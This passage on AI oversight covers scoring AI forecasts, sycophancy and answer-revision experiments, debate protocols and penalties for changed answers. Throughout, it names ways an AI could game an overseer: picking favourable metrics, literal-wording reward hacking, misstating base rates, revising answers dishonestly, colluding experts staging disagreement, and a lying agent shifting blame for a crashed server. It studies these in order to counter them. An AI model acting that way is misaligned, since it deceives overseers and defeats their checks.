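Words such as "likely" create a similar problem because readers attach different numbers to them. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Kent (1964), who had helped produce the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he had meant about a 65% chance of an attack. A State Department official had taken the phrase to mean a much lower chance. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, and their answers ranged from about 20% to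 about 80%.

Publishing a definition of each word only partly solves this. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90%. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, asked people in 24 countries what such phrases meant in sentences from the panel's reports. People typically gave probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Their answers were closer to the official meaning when the phrase appeared beside its numerical range.

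An AI that calls a failure "unlikely" could later say it meant 5% if nothing fails, or 40% if something does. The simplest fix is to require it to give a number.

### Turning a vague warning into a commitment

Suppose a company asks an AI whether to replace its customer-service chatbot with a cheaper one, and the AI answers that "performance may decline". No result could contradict this. "May" leaves room for no decline, "performance" could mean speed, accuracy or customer satisfaction, and the answer has no deadline. The overseer can make the warning specific enough to score.

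#### Listing what would refute it

First, the overseer asks what result would show that the AI was wrong. The AI might answer that it expects the share of enquiries resolved without a human to be at least 2 percentage points lower over the new chatbot's first 2,000 enquiries than over the old chatbot's last 2,000. A smaller fall, no change or a rise would refute the claim.

An AI could game this by listing only results that almost certainly won't happen, such as the new chatbot resolving nothing. It could also choose the one measure it expects to look good on, just as Kepler's agent could leave parts of the screen out of its predictions. The overseer should therefore choose the measure, or at least approve it before the trial starts.

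#### Asking independent readers

Next, the overseer gives several readers the commitment and a few invented results, and asks which results would refute it. If they disagree about whether a fall of 1.9 points would, the wording needs to be more precise. The readers shouldn't know the real result or which answer would help the AI. Barnes and Christiano used a similar role in their debates, a "question-definer" who ruled on what the original physics question meant without seeing the debate or the correct answer.

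All the readers may miss the same loophole. If a customer gives up and closes the chat, the software might count the enquiry as resolved. The AI could then keep to the wording of its commitment while the service got worse. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) calls this linguistic reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the literal wording of a criterion but not its intended meaning. It suggests several warning signs, including a response that scores well on one rubric but not on another meant to measure the same thing. Here, the overseer could also count the customers who contact the company again within a week.

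#### Giving no credit for uncommitted claims

If readers can't say what would refute a claim, the AI should get no credit for it, even if events seem to confirm it. *ClaimDiff-RL* applies a version of this rule in its scoring. A judge looks for differences between the model's description of an image and a reference description, then checks them against the image. If it finds no differences, the model gets a neutral reward instead of the maximum, because otherwise a short or non-committal description could get a perfect score.

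It also multiplies the reward by exp(−c × max(0, n − q)), where n is the number of hedging phrases, q is a free allowance that depends on the description's length, and c sets the penalty's size. With c = 0.1 and an allowance of two, a description with five hedges would keep 74% of its reward. The allowance lets a description express some honest uncertainty without penalty. In the experiment, this penalty cut hedging phrases from 1.75 to 0.89 per 100 words, while the numbers of false claims and missing facts hardly changed.

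The program that counts hedges looks for particular phrases, so a model could learn to hedge in ways the program misses. A model could also use the hedges it is allowed without penalty on the claims that matter most and state trivial ones with confidence. In response, an overseer could ban hedges on a few important claims and require a probability for each instead.

#### Scoring what the claim rules out

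Finally, the overseer can reward the AI for making predictions that rule out plausible results. Suppose the company has records of many earlier chatbot changes, half of which led to no fall in the resolution rate. The prediction "performance may decline" rules out none of those past results, "the resolution rate will fall" rules out half, and "it will fall by 2 to 5 points" might rule out 80%.

Rewarding the AI for the share of possible results it rules out would encourage it to sound more certain than it is, so the score also has to depend on what happens. One way is to have the AI divide 100% probability among the possible results. Its score is then log₂(p/q), where p is the probability it gave the actual result and q is the fraction of past cases in which that result occurred.

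| Change in resolution rate | Share of past changes | AI's forecast | Score if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fall | 50% | 10% | −2.32 |
| Fall of less than 2 points | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Fall of 2 to 5 points | 20% | 50% | +1.32 |
| Fall of more than 5 points | 10% | 20% | +1.00 |

If the AI believes this forecast, it expects to score 0.63 on average. An AI that stays vague by repeating the past frequencies scores zero whatever happens. An AI that exaggerates by putting 97% on a fall of 2 to 5 points, and 1% on each of the other outcomes, expects to score −0.95. As with the Brier score, the AI gets its best expected score under this rule by reporting what it believes. An honest AI also never expects to score below zero, so it has no reason to prefer a vague answer.

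The AI could still inflate its score by misleading the overseer about the past frequencies. If it persuaded the overseer that falls of 2 to 5 points had followed only 10% of past changes, the same forecast would earn 2.32 instead of 1.32 when such a fall happened. The overseer should therefore calculate the frequencies from the company's own records before asking the AI for its forecast.

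## When to allow a change of mind

Suppose an AI forecasts that a cheaper chatbot will lower the share of enquiries resolved by 2 to 5 percentage points, and then learns that the new chatbot can't read attachments. An honest AI will want to predict a larger fall. A dishonest AI that has seen the first trial results will also want to change its forecast, to look accurate. A rule that punishes every change stops the dishonest AI, but also makes the honest one stand by a number it no longer believes.

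How much harm such a rule does depends on how models treat their first answers. Experiments have found that models sometimes cling to wrong answers and sometimes abandon right ones under pressure.

### Clinging to a first answer

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which models chose which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. The researchers then told each model a second model's answer and accuracy (from 50% to 100%), and asked for a final answer. They had invented the second model, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. In half of the conditions, the first model could see its own earlier answer, and in the other half the researchers replaced that answer with "xx".

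Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. When it received advice that contradicted its first answer, it changed 39.2% of visible answers and 85.0% of hidden ones. With no advice, and so no new information, it never changed a visible answer, but its confidence in that answer ended up about 21 percentage points too high.

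The effect disappeared when the researchers told the model that the visible answer came from another model. The model then changed the answer about as often when the answer was visible (33.2%) as when it was hidden (31.3%). *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a similar pattern in six open-weight models, which were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. An overseer who wants a model to reconsider can therefore keep its first answer in a log and either hide it from the model or present it as someone else's.

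Writing out the reasons for an answer may make a model less likely to abandon it. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, placed prepared answers to arithmetic problems in Claude Sonnet 4.6's side of a conversation, then had a user push back. The pushback made the model abandon correct answers 17 to 32 percentage points more often when they were given without working, but only 4 to 6 points more often when they came with full working. The model also kept wrong answers more often when they came with faulty working and the user disputed them without proposing an alternative. These figures come from only 21 test cases, and it was unclear whether working protected correct answers in new cases. Still, an overseer who asks for a complete argument at the start may get an AI that is slower to notice the argument's mistakes.

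### Abandoning a correct answer

Gemma also gave too much weight to disagreement. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer to a two-option question, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other option. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall to 0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 63%, so it should keep its answer. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, its confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as it should have. In this example, a shift that large would lower the model's confidence to about 37%, and it would switch answers.

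Gemma usually switched to an adviser's answer when its own initial confidence was below 77%, even if the adviser was right only 50% of the time, which is no better than a coin toss on such questions.

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured how often an uninformative challenge does harm and how often it does good. Small open-weight models answered multiple-choice questions, and the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The models could then write a reply of limited length before giving a final answer.

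| Model and questions | Reply limit (tokens) | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| OLMo-2 7B, ARC-Challenge | 1,024 | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 |

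When given room to reason, the Qwen models corrected far more of their mistakes. Qwen3-4B's correction rate rose by 31 points, while the rate at which it abandoned right answers rose by 5. If a model corrects a share c of its wrong answers and abandons a share k of its right ones, a challenge raises accuracy only if the model was initially right less than c/(c + k) of the time. OLMo-2 was initially right 76.6% of the time, above its threshold of 74.2%, and its accuracy fell by 1.2 points after the challenge, though a drop that small could be due to chance.

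Other models do much worse. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found that two small models abandoned 42–43% of their right answers under pushback and corrected only 12.5–14% of their wrong ones. By Lee's formula, challenging them would help only if less than about a quarter of their initial answers were right.

Making a model less willing to change its answers can also stop it from correcting its mistakes. When Lee steered Qwen3-4B's activations until it never abandoned a right answer, the share of wrong answers it corrected fell from 13.8% to 1.5%. The model had to answer without reasoning, so abandoning right answers and correcting wrong ones may be easier to separate when it can reason first.

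Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the larger models that Huang and Zhang tested, often redid the sum when a user challenged its arithmetic, and most of those replies ended with the right answer. When the user expressed a fairly confident opposing opinion, Sonnet abandoned wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones, usually without showing any new working. An overseer who only counted changed answers would miss this difference.

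### What new evidence has to contain

A model can correct a sum by redoing it, but thinking for longer won't supply a fact it never learned. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) collected 81 wrong answers to short factual questions that Qwen2.5-7B had repeated when asked again. Asking several more times fixed two of them, while starting a new chat or letting the model abstain fixed none. Telling the model the correct answer fixed 75–95%, depending on the wording.

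Tran also gave models a sentence retrieved from a collection of documents. The sentence corrected 67–76% of such errors when it contained the answer, and at most 12% when it didn't. But models also abandoned right answers when users supplied plausible wrong ones. The models seem to adopt whatever answer they are given, so someone has to check new evidence before it can justify a change of answer.

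### Having to justify a decision

People also think differently depending on whether they have already taken a position. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about four political issues, including the death penalty. Half wrote down their thoughts before stating their positions, and half did so afterwards. Some expected their answers to stay confidential. The others expected to justify their positions to another participant, who was liberal, conservative or of unknown views. Raters scored the complexity of the written thoughts from 1 to 7, with low scores for one-sided thinking:

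| Expected audience | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Taking a position first made people's thinking simpler when they expected to defend that position, but not when nobody was going to question them. People who wrote their thoughts first considered more sides of an issue if they didn't know the audience's views, and moved their positions towards those views if they knew them. Those who took a position first showed no significant shift towards the audience, so early commitment seems to have reduced pandering while making people more defensive. The differences are small on a seven-point scale, and more complex thinking isn't necessarily more accurate.

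Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement. The helpful kind requires an audience that people respect but whose views they don't know, and no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. Tetlock and Mellers (2011) note in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* that accountability can also make people put more into a failing course of action.

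This carries over to models only in part. Gemma's tendency to stick to its own answers resembles people's defence of their positions, but its overreaction to disagreement doesn't. People in the experiment who expected an awkward conversation reported feeling more nervous. A model may treat "someone will question you" as another line in the prompt, unless training has attached a reward to what happens next. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) asks whether accountability changes how people think or only what they say they think, and the same doubt applies to a model's written reasoning.

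A direct test would give models the same audiences and the same two orders but ask factual questions so that researchers could measure accuracy as well as complexity. Until someone runs that test, the human results are a reason to let an AI reason before it commits, to hide the judge's opinions from it, and to avoid rewarding consistency for its own sake.

### Letting experts concede

In most of the debates described so far, neither side could concede. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed-side debate with a protocol in which two expert models look for the point their disagreement depends on. After each exchange, either expert can keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model then gives the final answer.

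The 620 questions came from three sets of expert-level problems: GPQA, SuperGPQA and the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam. Jiang and colleagues kept only questions on which exactly one of the two experts was initially right. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B.

| Source of the final answer | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
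| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Judge, after debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Judge, after two independent arguments | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Judge, after disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| The stronger expert's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

In each case one of the two experts was right, so choosing between them by coin toss would have scored 50%, about the same as debate. Disagreement resolution did better overall, but most of the gain came from one pair of experts. Always trusting the stronger expert would have done slightly better than disagreement resolution, though an overseer may not know in advance which expert is stronger.

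The judge contributed little to these results. GPT-4o-mini accepted the experts' agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, so accuracy depended almost entirely on which expert gave way. The paper's counts of each expert's moves show how often each one gave up a right answer and a wrong one:

| Expert | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
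| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

GPT-4o conceded almost regardless of whether it was right, so an opponent that never conceded could have beaten it with any answer. Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts are honest and say that dishonest experts would make both protocols vulnerable. Two colluding experts could stage a disagreement and then settle on a false answer, which the judge would almost certainly accept. In a debate with one honest side, the judge hears the honest case to the end, although judges this weak may not recognise it.

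The results exclude errors that both experts share, because the researchers kept only questions on which the experts disagreed. Suppose two experts answer 1,000 questions. They give the same right answer to 600 and the same wrong answer to 150, and on the other 250 one is right and one is wrong. At the rates above, disagreement resolution would produce 755 right answers and debate about 723. But after disagreement resolution the experts would agree on nearly all 1,000 questions, so their agreement wouldn't distinguish most of the 245 wrong answers from the right ones.

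An overseer who had recorded both experts' answers before they talked would still know which 250 were in dispute and could send those to a person. But finding the 150 shared errors would take a check that doesn't rely on either expert, or a third model that makes different mistakes.

### Recording the judge's first belief

The judge may also have an opinion before the debate starts. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked judges to choose between two statements and rate their confidence from 0 to 100, both before and after a debate. The statements covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. About half of the human judges began with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued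 for three turns each without seeing the judge's initial answers.

| Judge | Protocol | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
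| Gemma 3 4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The gain for people may be smaller than it looks. They started below 50%, so their accuracy would have risen by almost nine points even if they had all tossed a coin for their second answer. A group that answered twice without reading a debate would show how much of the gain came from such guessing. The final gap between debate and consultancy is about nine points, which could easily arise by chance in groups of roughly 90 and 80 people.

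In another condition, the researchers instructed models to hold a true or a false general belief. Debate then slightly raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy when the belief was true, from 91.4% to 93.4%, and slightly lowered it when the belief was false, from 13.1% to 8.1%. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. A model that keeps a belief it was told to hold may just be following instructions, so these figures are weaker evidence about stubbornness than the human ones.

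Recording judges' beliefs and confidence helps an overseer decide how much weight to give each verdict. Human verdicts given after a debate were 61.3% accurate overall, and 74.0% accurate when confidence was at least 75. Weighting people's votes by confidence gave 65.3% accuracy, while letting them discuss the debate brought no improvement. In three-judge panels made up of copies of one model, an outnumbered judge switched to the majority's verdict 25.8% of the time when it was right and 17.7% when it was wrong. The overseer should therefore collect each verdict before the judges talk to each other.

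Tetlock and colleagues' results suggest keeping a judge's first belief private, because a judge who expects to defend it may become harder to persuade. Everyone in Carro and colleagues' experiment recorded a belief, so the experiment can't show whether recording it affected the final verdicts. Asking only half of the judges to record a belief would test this.

### Comparing revision rules

| Rule | What a liar who learns the check can do | What an honest AI that finds a mistake can do |
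|---|---|---|
| No change | Nothing | Nothing |
| Change only on new evidence | Pass something off as evidence | Correct it only if the mistake came to light through evidence |
| Change with a logged reason | Invent a reason | Correct it and explain why |
| Score both the first and final answers | Change, but keep the first answer's score | Correct it, but keep the first answer's score |

Banning changes makes sense in the digit game, where an honest player already sees the whole image and has nothing to learn. It makes less sense in a long investigation. Requiring new evidence for a change is less strict, but it would have ruled out most of the corrections in Lee's experiment, where the models found their mistakes just by working longer.

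A logged reason allows those corrections, but the reason may not match the change. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) finds that when users keep pushing back, strong reasoning models most often fail by reasoning correctly but switching to a wrong final answer. The log would then contain a good argument for the answer the model gave up. An overseer can catch this by giving another model the reasoning without the answer and having it identify which answer the reasoning supports. Asking for a reason may do little to prevent bad changes. When Lee told Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason, it still abandoned 7.3% of its right answers, compared with 7.9% without that instruction.

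Scoring both the AI's first answer and its revised answer removes one motive for sticking to a mistake, since nothing the AI says later can improve the first score. But giving an extra reward for improvement would encourage the AI to start with a wrong answer.

Confidence should affect the score only through a rule that compares it with the outcome. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions and state their confidence, then decide whether to show a user the answer or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. A confident model may therefore stand by its answer whether or not it is right. In a debate, only one side can win, so if both put their chances well above 50%, at least one is overconfident. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll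 Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) builds on this simple extra test.

### Charging a small cost for changes

An overseer can also allow any change but deduct points for it. Suppose a question has two possible answers, a right final answer earns one point, and changing the answer loses 0.1 points. If the AI now thinks its first answer has probability p of being right, switching raises its expected score by 1 − 2p before the deduction.

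| Chance that the first answer is right | Expected gain from switching | After the charge | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.20 | −0.30 | Keep |
| 48% | +0.04 | −0.06 | Keep |
| 40% | +0.20 | +0.10 | Switch |
| 10% | +0.80 | +0.70 | Switch |

The AI switches only when p is below 45%. The charge deters changes based on slight doubts and allows those backed by good evidence. It does little to help an AI that misjudges the evidence. The model that overreacted to an adviser and fell to 37% would still calculate an expected gain of about a quarter of a point from switching, before the charge. A charge of 0.3 would stop it, but would also stop a well-calibrated AI from correcting any answer to which it gave more than a 35% chance of being right.

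A small penalty for changing its story doesn't deter a liar that adapts to the evidence either. Suppose the agent that crashed the server has blamed the disk, but the log shows the disk was fine. If the overseer does no more checking, switching the blame to the network raises the agent's chance of escaping blame from 0 to 100%. If escaping is worth one point to the agent, only a penalty of at least one point would deter the switch, and with a penalty that large, no honest agent would correct a mistake.

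The overseer can avoid this by treating every changed answer as a new commitment that needs its own check. When the lying agent switches to blaming the network, the overseer reads the network log, which disproves that story too. The liar still escapes only if the coin toss favoured its first story, while an honest agent can use what the first log revealed. The overseer has to read a second log whenever an agent changes its account, so a small penalty for each change discourages agents from switching over trivial doubts.
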